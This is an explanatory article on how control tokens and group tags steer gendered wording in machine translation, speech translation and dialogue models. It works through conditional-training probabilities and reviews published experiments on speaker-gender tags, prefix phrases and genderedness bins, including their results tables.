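# Group tags and control tokens for controlling gendered wording in generated text

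## How a model chooses gendered words, and what a tag adds

Group tags and control tokens are short labels that developers add to the input of a text generator, such as a translation system or a chatbot, to influence how its output marks gender. A control token is any label that a model receives in both training and use to select a property of the output. A group tag is a control token that states a person's demographic group, here the gender of a speaker, an addressee or someone the text mentions. Researchers began using these labels for gender around 2018, first in machine translation and soon afterwards in dialogue. Their models often had to choose between "he" and "she" when the input didn't indicate which was correct, and tended to choose whichever the training data made more likely.

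In translation, the problem arises when the target language marks gender and the source language doesn't. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". *Gender-Aware Natural Language Translation* (Kuczmarski and Johnson, 2018) gives the example "O bir doktor", which can become "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor". *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way, 2019) gives an example from English to French, where "I am happy" becomes "Je suis heureux" if the speaker is a man and "Je suis heureuse" if she is a woman. Words like "heureuse", "she", "king" and Spanish "la doctora" are gendered realisations, which are words or word forms in the output that mark someone as male or female. English can sometimes use "they" instead, but a French adjective often has no neutral alternative. The problem also occurs within a single language, since a chatbot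 writing a story about a nurse will probably need a pronoun by the second sentence.

### What models do without a tag

A human translator looks to the context for the speaker's gender. The translation systems of the late 2010s mostly translated each sentence in isolation, and when a sentence didn't indicate the speaker's gender, they produced the statistically most likely form, according to Vanmassenhove and colleagues. Later models have far more text to draw on but still tend to choose the most likely form in such cases.

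*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models choose the masculine when the source text doesn't specify gender. The researchers took a standard set of English sentences about people in various professions and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". Three models then translated the sentences into Italian, where the article or noun usually shows gender. Among the translations with a detectable gender, the general-purpose model Llama2 used the masculine 85.3% of the time. The figure was 85.6% after further training on translation data, and 75.2% after additional training on translation instructions. Even when the sentences included "he" or "she", the best of the three models got both versions of a sentence right in only 36.7% of pairs.

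Basque, like Turkish, has no gendered pronouns. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, ran 1,827 Basque sentences about occupations through systems that included Google Translate and two large 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Every system used masculine forms in Spanish and French more often than the Basque labour statistics would warrant. The worst case was "housekeeper", where 96.5% of workers are women. But the occupation itself also works as a cue. In GPT-5's Spanish translations, the share of feminine forms per occupation correlated with the real share of women at 0.49. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translation, reports the same masculine default in two models translating from English.

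### The choice as a probability

A text generator takes an input x and assigns a probability to every possible output y, written p(y|x). It does so word by word, as See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, set out for a chatbot:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The program that runs the model can then draw words at random according to these probabilities or search for the most probable output. This choice affects gendered wording considerably, as the worked example below shows.

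Conditional training adds a label c to the conditions, so that the model learns p(y|x,c). First a labelling function, which may be a simple rule or a trained classifier, goes through the training examples and gives each pair (x, y) its label. See and colleagues wanted to control how often their chatbot asked questions, so their rule checked whether each reply contained a question mark. Then training proceeds as usual, with the model adjusting its parameters to make the next word of the real reply more probable, except that it now has the label as well as the input. The loss for a reply of n words is

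loss = −(1/n) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The label can go at the end of the input, serve as the symbol that starts the output, or be given to the model at every step of generation. See and colleagues found the last option most effective. When the model is in use, there is no reply to label yet, so a person or a surrounding program sets c to the value they want.

The two distributions fit together through elementary probability. If every example has exactly one label, the probability of an output is the sum of its probabilities together with each label:

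p(y|x) = Σ p(c, y|x), summing over c

The product rule splits each term in two, which gives

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(y|x,c), again summing over c

The factor p(c|x) is the probability of each label given the input, before the model has written anything. An ordinary model has no component that calculates it, but it is implicit in the word probabilities and can be thought of as a prediction of gender. The factor p(y|x,c) is the probability of the text that follows, given the input and the label. Setting the tag to "female" makes p(female|x) equal to 1 and p(male|x) equal to 0, which reduces the sum to p(y|x, female) and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

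In practice, unlike in this ideal case, a network learns both factors with the same parameters from limited text, and p(y|x, female) reflects everything that occurred with the label in training, including patterns unrelated to grammar.

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) turned the formula into a procedure in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*. Their model first draws a "male" or "female" token at random, with probabilities that training has matched to a chosen target, and then writes the answer after that token. A token that the model draws for itself in this way is a steering token.

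### A worked example

Kuczmarski and Johnson report figures for a Turkish-English corpus used to train a translation model. They sorted the sentence pairs by looking for gendered words on the English side, such as "she", "his", "mother" and "father".

| Gendered words in the English sentence | Share of training pairs |
|---|---|
| Male only | 1.34% |
| Female only | 0.48% |
| Both | 0.08% |
| Neither | 98.10% |

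Fewer than one pair in fifty has a single gender, and about 74% of those are male (1.34 / (1.34 + 0.48)).

Suppose a model trained on this corpus meets "O bir doktor" and has learned nothing about doctors in particular. Its guess would then follow the corpus, with p(male|x) = 0.74 and p(female|x) = 0.26. Suppose further that once the gender is settled it gives the obvious translation a probability of 0.9, leaving 0.1 for other phrasings. Then

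p("He is a doctor" | x) = 0.74 × 0.9 ≈ 0.67

p("She is a doctor" | x) = 0.26 × 0.9 ≈ 0.23

If the program draws at random according to the model's probabilities, about 74 translations in 100 will have "he". If it always takes the more probable sentence, all 100 will. The second method therefore exaggerates the three-to-one imbalance in the data, even though the model's probabilities match the data. With the tag set to "female", "She is a doctor" has a probability of 0.9 and "He is a doctor" has a probability close to zero, so the choice of method no longer matters.

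The example simplifies in two ways. First, the 74% comes from all the single-gender pairs, including those where the English word is "father" and the Turkish is just as explicit, so the figure for sentences with a bare "o" could be different. Second, the example leaves out cues that real models have, such as the profession. The same system that produced "he" for the doctor produced "she" for the nurse. The probability p(c|x) varies with the profession, and a program that always picks the likelier word turns even a slight leaning into a fixed stereotype.

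Something similar happens in dialogue. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) trained an untagged model on conversations from a fantasy text-adventure game and had it search for probable replies. In the training conversations, 73% of the gendered words were male. Even where all the gendered words in the human reply were female, nearly 78% of the gendered words the model produced were male.

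A tag specifies which gender to use, but the model still has fewer feminine examples to learn from. It learns p(y|x, female) from 0.48% of the corpus and p(y|x, male) from almost three times as much. Kuczmarski and Johnson therefore repeated the female pairs more often in training, warning that the model might otherwise produce masculine translations more reliably than feminine ones.

### Politeness and target languages

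Tags were used to control politeness before they were used to control gender. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) studied translation from English into German, where "you" can become the informal "du" or the polite "Sie" and the English sentence often doesn't show which is right. They trained a model on 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. Using rules that looked for German pronouns and imperatives, they labelled 1.09 million pairs as informal and 0.48 million as polite, and they put the label at the end of the English sentence. In each round of training they left the label off about half of these pairs so that the model would also work without one. They also put random labels on some neutral sentences, which taught the model to ignore the label when it was irrelevant.

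They tested the model on 2,000 sentences containing "you" or a related form:

| Label at the end of the input | Polite output | Informal output | Neutral output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 351 | 1,471 | 178 |
| Polite | 1,728 | 64 | 208 |
| Informal | 28 | 1,831 | 141 |
| Human reference translation | 524 | 1,047 | 429 |

The row without a label shows the same pattern as the Turkish example. Informal sentences made up about 69% of the marked training pairs and 67% of the marked reference translations, but 81% of the model's marked output. Adding a label nearly reversed the balance. However, "You foolish boy" came out informal even with the polite label, presumably because the training data contained few similar phrases addressed to someone as "Sie". When each sentence had the label that matched its reference translation, the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with that reference, rose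 from 20.7 to 23.9. Sennrich and colleagues listed the gender of the people in a conversation as another feature such labels could control.

In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, published later in 2016, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues put a token at the start of the input to name the language they wanted, such as Spanish. This let one model handle up to twelve language pairs with no change to its architecture. A model trained only on Portuguese-English and English-Spanish pairs could even translate from Portuguese to Spanish. Vanmassenhove and colleagues cite both projects as precedents for their own gender tags. In a literature review, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) cautioned that translation models might need a redesign to read gender tags correctly. That looks like a minor worry, since language tokens didn't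 require one.

### How a tag differs from other remedies

An instruction in plain language, such as "make half the nurses men", relies on the model's general ability to follow requests, whereas a tag gets its meaning from labelled examples in training. The difference is large when the goal is to control a balance over many answers. When Jiang and colleagues stated the desired percentages in the prompt, the average error was higher than with no percentages in all four models they tested. This is weaker evidence about requests for "she" in a single sentence, which are easier to follow.

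Rebalancing the training data changes the probability p(c|x) itself for every user, but gives users no way to control the gendered wording themselves. The usual method is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each gendered example with the genders swapped. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026), this method made the next-word probabilities of GPT-2, a small model, more even between male and female words. However, augmentation doubles the training set if every sentence gets a counterpart, and Sun and colleagues note that blind swapping produces sentences like "he gave birth".

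Rewriting leaves the generator alone and edits the finished text, for instance by changing "heureux" to "heureuse" afterwards.

### What the label states

The formula doesn't specify where c comes from, and in practice it has two quite different sources. Dinan and colleagues derived their labels from the output, sorting replies into four classes, or genderedness bins, according to the male and female words they contained. A token of this kind describes the text rather than any person, so a woman and a man who both answer "I saw the king" get the same label. This method requires only a word list, but the label can be no better than the list. Theirs lacked "hag" and "wench", both common in the fantasy dialogues.

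Vanmassenhove and colleagues took their training text from European Parliament debates. They matched each sentence to the member who had spoken it and used records about the members to add a group tag, "FEMALE" or "MALE", at the front. Every sentence a woman spoke got the "FEMALE" tag, whether or not any word in the French translation showed her gender.

The formula holds for both, but the two kinds of tag affect the probabilities differently. If the label describes the output, each sentence belongs to only one class, and a perfectly trained model would give it no probability under any other label. With a group tag, the classes overlap. Men and women are both likely to say "Je suis d'accord" ("I agree"), so it has a fair probability under either tag. Switching the tag changes the output only to the extent that men's and women's sentences differed in the training data.

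The tags of Kuczmarski and Johnson fall in between. Users will read "female" as a statement about the doctor, but the labels came from words in the English sentence. For "O bir doktor" the two readings agree. They can differ when a sentence mentions a second person, because matching against a word list finds "father" but doesn't show whose gender was in question.

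## Tags that state the speaker's gender

The speaker's gender is the easiest information to put in a group tag because each sentence has one speaker and so needs only one label. Vanmassenhove and colleagues took the genders for their European Parliament tags from a list of members that another research group had released. Those genders were predicted, so some labels may be wrong. The labelled text covers 20 language pairs. The English-French part contains 1.44 million sentence pairs, and men spoke 67.39% of them.

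### Ten languages with and without the tag

The researchers translated from English into ten languages. For each language, they trained one system with the tag and one without, and tested both on 2,000 random sentences. They expected the tag to help most in French, Spanish, Greek, Italian and Portuguese, where adjectives and even some verb forms can show the speaker's gender. They included the other five languages, which have no such agreement, because linguists have reported that men and women also choose different words and constructions, and a tag might help to reproduce those differences.

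| Target language | Agreement with the speaker | BLEU, untagged | BLEU, tagged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Yes | 37.82 | 39.26 | +1.44* |
| Italian | Yes | 31.46 | 31.75 | +0.29* |
| Portuguese | Yes | 36.11 | 36.33 | +0.22 |
| Greek | Yes | 31.38 | 31.54 | +0.16 |
| Spanish | Yes | 42.47 | 42.28 | −0.19 |
| Danish | No | 36.69 | 37.00 | +0.31* |
| Dutch | No | 28.35 | 28.22 | −0.13 |
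| German | No | 28.28 | 28.05 | −0.23 |
| Swedish | No | 35.42 | 35.19 | −0.23 |
| Finnish | No | 21.82 | 21.35 | −0.47* |

*Statistically significant change.

French was the only language with a large gain. Spanish marks the speaker's gender in much the same way as Italian, yet its score fell slightly. Danish improved although it has no agreement for the tag to correct, and Finnish, which has no grammatical gender, got significantly worse. Excluding French, the languages with agreement gained 0.12 points on average and those without it lost 0.15. This fits the hypothesis only weakly, because each score comes from one trained system and retraining it can shift BLEU by a few tenths of a point.

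The researchers then tested the French systems on women's and men's sentences separately. They expected the tags to help most with women's sentences, since the untagged system had learned mainly from men's.

| French test sentences | BLEU, untagged | BLEU, tagged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, by women | 37.75 | 38.97 | +1.22 |
| All, by men | 37.58 | 38.71 | +1.13 |
| First person singular, by women | 37.32 | 38.57 | +1.25 |
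| First person singular, by men | 39.00 | 39.66 | +0.66 |

Women's first-person sentences gained the most, nearly twice as much as men's. Across all sentences, however, men's improved almost as much as women's. A system that favours masculine forms already gets most endings right for male speakers, so much of the French improvement probably came from something other than gender agreement.

### Why BLEU is a weak measure of agreement

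BLEU only measures overlap with a reference, so writing "heureux" for "heureuse" lowers the score no more than using a harmless synonym. Few words depend on the speaker's gender. Vanmassenhove and colleagues point out that parliamentary speech is formal and doesn't often use "I".

The share is small even in MuST-SHE, a set of sentences from TED talks compiled to test gender in translation. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, counted 810 to 840 such words among about 30,000, or less than 3%. They therefore measured gender accuracy directly. They took the words that the test set marks as depending on the speaker, excluded those for which the system had chosen a different word, and calculated the percentage of the rest that had the right gender. Half the speakers are women, so a system that always writes the masculine scores about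 50%.

A system can have a higher BLEU score than another but lower gender accuracy. In translation into Italian, a text system with no information about the speaker had the highest BLEU score in the study, 33.59, but a gender accuracy of only 51.45%. The best speech system scored 27.79 on BLEU and 87.02% on gender accuracy. Newer quality scores are similarly poor at detecting gender errors. *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a comparison of 22 speech translation systems, found small differences in overall quality between male and female speakers for most systems, but much larger gaps on a dedicated gender test.

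For one female speaker, Vanmassenhove's untagged French system produced "je suis heureux" and the tagged system produced "je suis heureuse". But in another woman's sentence, both systems produced "embarrassé" where the French should have been "embarrassée" or "gênée". The tag makes the feminine form more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Perhaps the training data had too few examples of women describing themselves as embarrassed. The politeness label's failure on "You foolish boy" may have a similar cause.

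### "Pense" and "crois"

In many of the sentences with improved BLEU scores, the tagged system chose different words from the untagged one. For example, the untagged system produced "J'ai un nombre de commentaires" ("I have a number of comments"), while the tagged system matched the human reference translation, "J'ai plusieurs remarques" ("I have several remarks"). Both translations are correct, but the second scores higher because it matches the reference.

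Another difference concerned "pense" ("think") and "crois" ("believe"). Vanmassenhove and colleagues ranked the most frequent French words for each gender to see whether the training data could explain it. "Crois" ranked 303rd among men's words and 373rd among women's, while "pense" ranked nearly the same in both lists, at 151 and 153. They connected this with linguistic studies that found women's speech less assertive, since "croire" expresses more confidence than "penser" in what follows. They concluded that a speaker's gender could be useful even when translating into languages without gender agreement, but called for more research before drawing general conclusions.

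The counts are good evidence that the tag carries information about vocabulary. The explanation about assertiveness is much less secure because it rests on one pair of verbs, and members of parliament may also differ by gender in age, office or the subjects they speak about. Much of the French text is translated from speeches in other languages, so a translator often chose the word "crois". A woman who sets the tag to get "heureuse" may also get, as a side effect, other wording typical of the women in the corpus.

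### Adding a phrase instead of a tag

Vanmassenhove's method requires a labelled corpus and a newly trained model. *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation with Black-box Context Injection* (Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg, 2019) describes a method that requires neither. The researchers put a phrase such as "She said to them:" before the sentence, translated the whole text with Google Translate, and removed the translated phrase from the result.

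The added phrase works through ordinary grammar. Strictly, it isn't a control token, because nobody trained the system to recognise it. In "She said to them: I love you", "I" refers to "she" and "you" refers to "them", so a translation system that has learned to follow such links will choose its verb forms accordingly. The colon also matters because the translation kept the same construction in 99.8% of cases, so a program could easily find and remove the added words, leaving a complete sentence.

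The researchers tested this on 1,244 sentences from a show by the comedian Sarah Silverman, with the Hebrew subtitles as the reference. Hebrew verbs can mark the gender of their subject, so the verb in "I work" is "oved" for a man and "ovedet" for a woman. Without a prefix, the translations had a BLEU score of 18.67. The table gives the scores with each prefix.

| Speaker in the prefix | No audience | "to him" | "to her" | "to them" |
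|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He said" | 19.20 | 19.25 | 19.30 | 19.50 |
| "I said" | 19.84 | not tested | not tested | 20.23 |
| "She said" | 20.80 | 20.82 | 20.98 | 20.97 |

Correctly stating that a woman was addressing several people improved the score by 2.3 points. But even the incorrect "He said:" improved it by about half a point. Moryossef and colleagues suspected that the word "said" made the output more conversational, which suited a comedy show. Comparing "He said to them" with "She said to them" removes this effect and leaves a difference of 1.47 points, about two thirds of the total gain.

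They also used a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, to find the verbs whose subject was "I". Without a prefix, far fewer of these verbs were feminine than in the subtitles. "He said" reduced the number further, and "She said" raised it close to, but still below, the number in the subtitles. This is stronger evidence than the BLEU scores because it concerns the words that the prefix should change.

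In a test with one example sentence for each of ten languages, the prefixes produced both the masculine and the feminine correctly in six, including Spanish, French and Polish. The Portuguese, Russian and Catalan sentences stayed masculine with either prefix, and the Czech one stayed feminine. One sentence per language is too few to tell how often the method fails, but failures should be expected wherever a model is poor at linking pronouns, as some language models still are. Llama2 got both versions right for only 13.1% of Manna and colleagues' paired "he" and "she" sentences.

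### Telling a language model who is speaking

With a chatbot, the added phrase can state the speaker's gender explicitly. In *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) added "the speaker is female" or "the speaker is male" to ChatGPT 3.5's translation instructions and tested the model on the MuST-SHE sentences. Gender accuracy rose from 54.0% to 96.5% in Spanish, from 56.7% to 95.3% in French and from 51.9% to 94.4% in Italian. BLEU scores also rose, by 1.9 to 4.8 points.

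For comparison, they put "FEMALE:" or "MALE:" before sentences for NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, without training it on these labels. Accuracy in the smaller of two versions rose from 52–54% to 72–78%. The model could make some use of the labels without training because they are English words. The labels were clearly less effective than instructions to ChatGPT, even though NLLB-200 had higher BLEU scores. A speaker tag may therefore be unnecessary when a capable language model does the translating, at least for sentences where only one person's gender is in question.

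Some people would rather not state a gender. In *Did I (she) or I (he) buy this?*, Popović, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Göldner (2025) had three language models translate Amazon reviews into two Slavic languages, with an instruction meant to reduce gender bias in first-person forms. The instruction reduced the bias but also caused other errors.

### When the tag contradicts the voice

Direct speech translation systems turn a recording into text in another language without transcribing it first. They can use the speaker's voice as a cue to gender, so a tag may contradict the voice. For some transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments, the voice suggests the wrong gender, and the tag has to override it.

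To train such systems, Gaido and colleagues labelled 2,294 TED speakers according to the pronouns in their TED profiles. About 70% of the recorded segments came from men. They started from an untagged model and trained one model with a gender tag in place of the symbol that starts the output. As an alternative, they made two specialised models, one trained further on only women's talks and the other on only men's, so that a user selects a gender by choosing a model.

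The data contained almost no speakers whose voices would lead the system to the wrong gender, so the researchers simulated them by giving every speaker the tag or specialised model for the opposite gender. The figures below show the percentage of Italian words with the requested gender.

| Voice and requested gender | Untagged model | One model with a tag | Two specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
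| Female voice, feminine | 33.62 | 69.83 | 79.84 |
| Male voice, masculine | 80.45 | 63.72 | 95.05 |
| Male voice, feminine | – | 45.78 | 64.57 |
| Female voice, masculine | – | 38.17 | 94.24 |

The tagged model used both the tag and the voice. When women's recordings had the "male" tag, nearly 62% of the Italian words were still feminine, which a general preference for the masculine can't explain. In French the tag had slightly more influence, and 55.77% of the words were masculine. The specialised models mostly produced the requested gender, although they were noticeably worse at producing feminine forms for male voices in both languages.

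A likely reason is that the tag and the voice always agreed in training, so the tagged model could reduce its errors by relying on either, and no example showed which should take priority. Each specialised model's final training contained only one kind of ending, so the model could ignore the voice. The drawback is having to maintain two models.

In Italian, the tag roughly doubled accuracy for women but reduced it for men, possibly because the tags started with random values, which disturbed the model's earlier tendencies. The tag also did not always affect every word about the speaker. For a woman who said "As a researcher, a professor", the tagged French model wrote the feminine "chercheuse" followed by the masculine "professeur". The specialised model made the same mistake.

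### Speech systems since 2025

If agreement between tag and voice in the training data caused the problem, adding examples where they disagree should help. Bansal, Joshi and colleagues at Microsoft added such examples in *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025). They had trained their original system on about 75,000 hours of speech with machine-made translations, and it got only 10.12% of women's gendered words right in Spanish and 8.81% in Italian. They had GPT-4 write masculine and feminine versions of the translations for 2 million recordings in which the speaker used a first-person pronoun. Then they continued the system's training with a token for masculine, feminine or automatic mode. Under the masculine token, for instance, both women's and men's recordings came with masculine translations. In automatic mode, the translation matched the voice.

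Across all speakers, the masculine mode produced the requested gender for 90.2% of words in Spanish and 88.2% in Italian, and the feminine mode for 89.1% and 87.5%. Bansal and colleagues didn't give separate figures for speakers whose voice conflicted with the mode, but MuST-SHE has about as many women as men. Even if all the errors came from those speakers, roughly three quarters of their words would still have had the requested gender, well above the 2020 tagged model's result. The mismatched examples probably contributed to the improvement, though the much larger training set may also have helped.

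When the speaker's gender isn't stated, a speech translation system's choice of gendered words depends heavily on how it processes sound. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) compared an older design, trained only for speech translation, with two newer ones that connect a speech component to a text translation model. The older system used the correct gender for 78.5% of the words referring to female speakers. The newer ones translated better overall but got only 50.7% and 14.3% of these words right, because the layers connecting their two parts lost most of the information about the voice.

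In the older design, the speaker's voice works rather like the phrase "She said". In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) masked parts of recordings to see which parts affected the gender used in the translation. They found that the model used first-person pronouns such as "I" to connect a gendered word with the speaker's voice. This connection could outweigh word frequencies in the training data. Of the 197 feminine words the model produced in Spanish, 173 were rarer in that data than their masculine counterparts.

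General-purpose speech models can be worse at identifying a speaker's gender from the voice. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) asked five such models, including GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5, to identify the gender of speakers with clearly male or female synthetic voices. The voices read first-person passages on stereotypically masculine, neutral or feminine topics, with no gendered words about the speaker. All five models were more likely to answer "female" as the topics became more feminine, even when the voice stayed the same. The worst model was wrong in 2% of cases when the topic matched the voice and in 90% when it didn't.

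## Tokens that set how gendered the output is

Speaker tags are of little use to an English-only chatbot, because "I" has no gender in English and adjectives don't change with the speaker. The problem is that, across many replies, kings and knights appear far more often than queens. Dinan and colleagues therefore labelled each reply by the gendered words in it, which didn't require knowing the gender of anyone in the conversation.

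### The fantasy dialogues

To choose their data, the researchers counted male and female words in six collections of English dialogue. In ConvAI2, a collection of small talk, 50.05% of the gendered words were male. The share was 69.76% in Reddit and 73.4% in LIGHT, which comes from the fantasy text-adventure game. They chose LIGHT because it was the most uneven, so it had more imbalance to correct than most other data.

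Crowdworkers wrote LIGHT in stages, first inventing characters with short self-descriptions and then playing those characters in pairs to write conversations. The gender imbalance existed before anyone wrote dialogue. LIGHT had 258 male characters and 159 female ones, besides many with no stated gender, and the self-descriptions mentioned men 1,238 times and women 439 times. For example, Farmer Bob's description is about eating what he grows and being close to the earth, while Farmer Bob's wife likes looking after the animals and helps Farmer Bob every day.

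### From a reply to a token

The labelling function checks whether a training reply contains any word from a female list and any word from a male list. The two results place the reply in one of four genderedness bins. The number of gendered words makes no difference, so one "sir" has the same effect as five uses of "king". The human replies in the test data fell into the bins as follows.

| Gendered words in the human reply | Share of test replies |
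|---|---|
| None | 60.65% |
| Male only | 27.21% |
| Female only | 7.61% |
| Both | 4.63% |

Training examples go through the same steps as this example from the test dialogues. One character accuses another of killing the accuser's mother and planning to marry a new woman in her place. The other replies that the woman is the accuser's new mother and demands respect for her. A human player wrote the next line, "Hey lady, how are you doing."

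The function finds "lady" on the female list and nothing on the male list, so the reply goes into the female-only bin. The function doesn't check "mother" and "woman" earlier in the conversation because they aren't part of the reply. A program then adds the bin's token to the end of the conversation. Eaton and Naghavi (2022), who repeated the experiment in *[Re] Reproduction and Extension of "Queens are Powerful too"*, wrote this token as "f1 m0", with 1 for "at least one" and 0 for "none". Training makes the model more likely to continue this input with "Hey lady, how are you doing". After training on enough of LIGHT's about 111,000 lines of dialogue, the model is more likely to use words like "lady", "queen" and "she" whenever the input ends with "f1 m0".

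When the chatbot is in use, the developer can set the token to "f0 m0" every time to ask for replies without gendered words.

The model had about 87.5 million parameters, which is small by later standards. It first learned to predict replies from about 2.2 billion Reddit comments, and only the last stage of training used LIGHT. The token added little training time. On a single graphics processor, Eaton and Naghavi needed 1.38 hours for the last stage with the token and 1.32 hours without it.

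A genderedness token influences which words occur but leaves open whom they refer to. In the example conversation, the model without tokens generated "i am sorry father", while a model with the female-only token and some extra training data generated "i am sorry mother". The apology went to a different person, and nobody's gender changed. In another dialogue, whose last line was "You are my hero!", the two models generated "you are a brave man!" and "you are a brave woman!". There the token changed the supposed gender of the same person.

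### Results with the matching token

In the main experiment, each test conversation came with the token that matched the human player's actual reply. Dinan and colleagues compared this method with two ways of changing the training data. One was counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a gender-swapped copy of every dialogue. The other added 507 new conversations, which crowdworkers wrote for a more gender-balanced set of characters. The workers were asked for diverse characters and shown examples of adventurous women, but they still invented three times as many male characters as female ones. The researchers discarded the male characters.

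In the table, the male share is the percentage of a model's gendered words that are male. F1 measures word overlap with the human reply. Low F1 scores are normal in open conversation because a good reply can differ from the one the player wrote.

| Model | Gendered words where the human used none | Male share where the human used only male words | Male share where the human used only female words | F1, all replies |
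|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no token | 2.37% | 90.26% | 77.99% | 11.42 |
| Swapped copies | 0.88% | 68.57% | 56.18% | 11.62 |
| New conversations | 2.76% | 86.43% | 72.10% | 10.44 |
| Token | 0.14% | 98.08% | 2.69% | 11.38 |
| All three combined | 0.14% | 97.94% | 7.13% | 11.99 |

The token had by far the largest effect. When the human player had used only female words, it reduced the male share of gendered words in the output from nearly 78% to under 3%. When the player had used no gendered words, it reduced their frequency in the output from about one word in 42 to one in 700. The combined model did no better on either measure, so the extra data can't explain the control over gendered wording.

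Dinan and colleagues write that each method improved on the baseline in the amount of gendered wording, the male share and F1, but their figures don't fully support this. The token alone left F1 almost unchanged, and the new conversations lowered it by a point and slightly increased the gendered words in otherwise neutral replies.

Training on swapped copies means that nobody has to choose a label when the model is in use. It also cuts the number of gendered words in the replies by more than half, even though swapping "king" for "queen" leaves the number in the training data unchanged. This may be because the program searches for the most probable reply. Suppose the baseline gives a probability of 0.5 to a reply with "king", 0.1 to the same reply with "queen" and 0.4 to a reply with neither. It will produce the reply with "king". If training on swapped copies evens out the first two at 0.3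 each, the model will produce the reply without a gendered word, which still has a probability of 0.4.

### One token for every reply

The matching token gives the model information about the correct answer. A deployed chatbot has no human reply to take the token from, so the main comparison measures how closely the model follows a token but doesn't predict how a deployed chatbot would behave. Dinan and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which the combined model received the same token for every conversation. The ranges below cover the four groups of test conversations, sorted by the bin of the human reply.

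| Token for all replies | Gendered words | Male share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gendered words | 0.14–0.24% | 25–82% | 11.61 |
| Male only | 6.27–7.22% | 96–98% | 10.60 |
| Female only | 4.77–5.84% | 7–16% | 10.57 |
| Both | 8.81–9.60% | 49–55% | 9.79 |
| Matching token | 0.14–8.81% | 7–98% | 11.99 |
| Baseline, no token | 2.37–3.66% | 78–90% | 11.42 |

Switching the token clearly changes the wording whatever the conversation is about. With the male-only token, "king", "sir" and "father" were among the model's 20 most frequent words, after the researchers removed function words such as "the". With the female-only token, "queen", "miss" and "she" took their place, and the token for no gendered words left none in the top 20. (The wide range of male shares in the first row means little, because so few gendered words were left to count.)

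Most of the gain in F1 disappears, however, when the token is fixed at "no gendered words". The combined model scored 0.57 points above the baseline with the matching token but only 0.19 above it with the fixed one, and the model trained on swapped copies matched that smaller gain without any token. Dinan and colleagues describe the differences in F1 between the fixed tokens as small, but the "both" token put the model 1.63 points below the baseline, a drop nearly three times as large as the improvement they report for their best result.

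The male-only token was also the more reliable of the two single-gender tokens. In every group, at least 96% of the gendered words it produced were male. With the female-only token, up to 16% were still male, and this share was highest where the human player had used only male words. This model's earlier training on Reddit, where about 70% of gendered words are male, may have left a tendency toward male words that the token didn't fully override. A shortage of female examples can't fully explain the difference, because the swapped copies should have given the model about as many female examples as male ones.

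No fixed token produces an ordinary amount of gendered wording with an even balance of male and female words, which might be what a developer wants most. The setting without gendered words suppresses them even when a character is talking to the queen, although about 39% of the human replies had at least one. The "both" setting gives nearly equal numbers of male and female words but makes gendered words about five times as frequent as in the human replies. Changing the token from one reply to the next would avoid this, but it requires a way to choose the token for each reply.

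### Offensive replies and human judgements

A classifier that detects offensive language flagged 14.25% of the baseline's replies, 13.0% of the human replies and 10.37% of the combined model's replies. Dinan and colleagues treat the reduction as a side benefit of their methods, but they didn't report a figure for the model with only the token. The improvement could therefore have come from the new conversations, whose writers had instructions to treat the genders as equal. The classifier also makes mistakes, and its percentages don't measure how serious the remaining offensive replies were.

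For the human evaluation, the researchers collected 100 conversations between crowdworkers and each of two models, the baseline and the combined model. They fixed the combined model's token at "no gendered words", as a deployed chatbot would, which they did not do in the main comparison. Evaluators then read pairs of conversations and chose which was more engaging and in which the speaker's gender was harder to guess. The researchers had found the gender question more effective than asking about sexism directly. The combined model's gender was significantly harder to guess, and evaluators found it about as engaging as the baseline.

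Avoiding gendered words apparently didn't make the combined model dull, as replacing "witch" with "person" and "king" with "someone" might have. With 100 conversations per model, though, a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The evaluation also doesn't isolate the token's effect, because the combined model had learned from the swapped dialogues and the new conversations too. Automatic counts show that the token removes gendered words on its own, but people didn't compare the token-only model with the baseline, so the token's effect on how engaging the replies are is unknown. Being unable to guess a speaker's gender is also a narrow test of bias, since a reply can belittle women without revealing the speaker's gender.

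### The 2022 reproduction

Eaton and Naghavi retrained all five models and confirmed the token's effect, but not the size of the problem it was meant to solve.

| Measure and model | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| **Gendered words where the human used none** | | |
| Baseline | 2.37% | 5.48% |
| Swapped copies | 0.88% | 5.35% |
| Token | 0.14% | 0.69% |
| **Male share where the human used only female words** | | |
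| Baseline | 77.99% | 42.07% |
| Swapped copies | 56.18% | 33.85% |
| Token | 2.69% | 4.70% |

In the reproduction, the baseline didn't favour male words in these replies. Swapped copies barely reduced the number of gendered words, so the large drop in the original may have depended on details of the training or the counting. The token worked in both experiments, and researchers later used the bins in larger chatbots.

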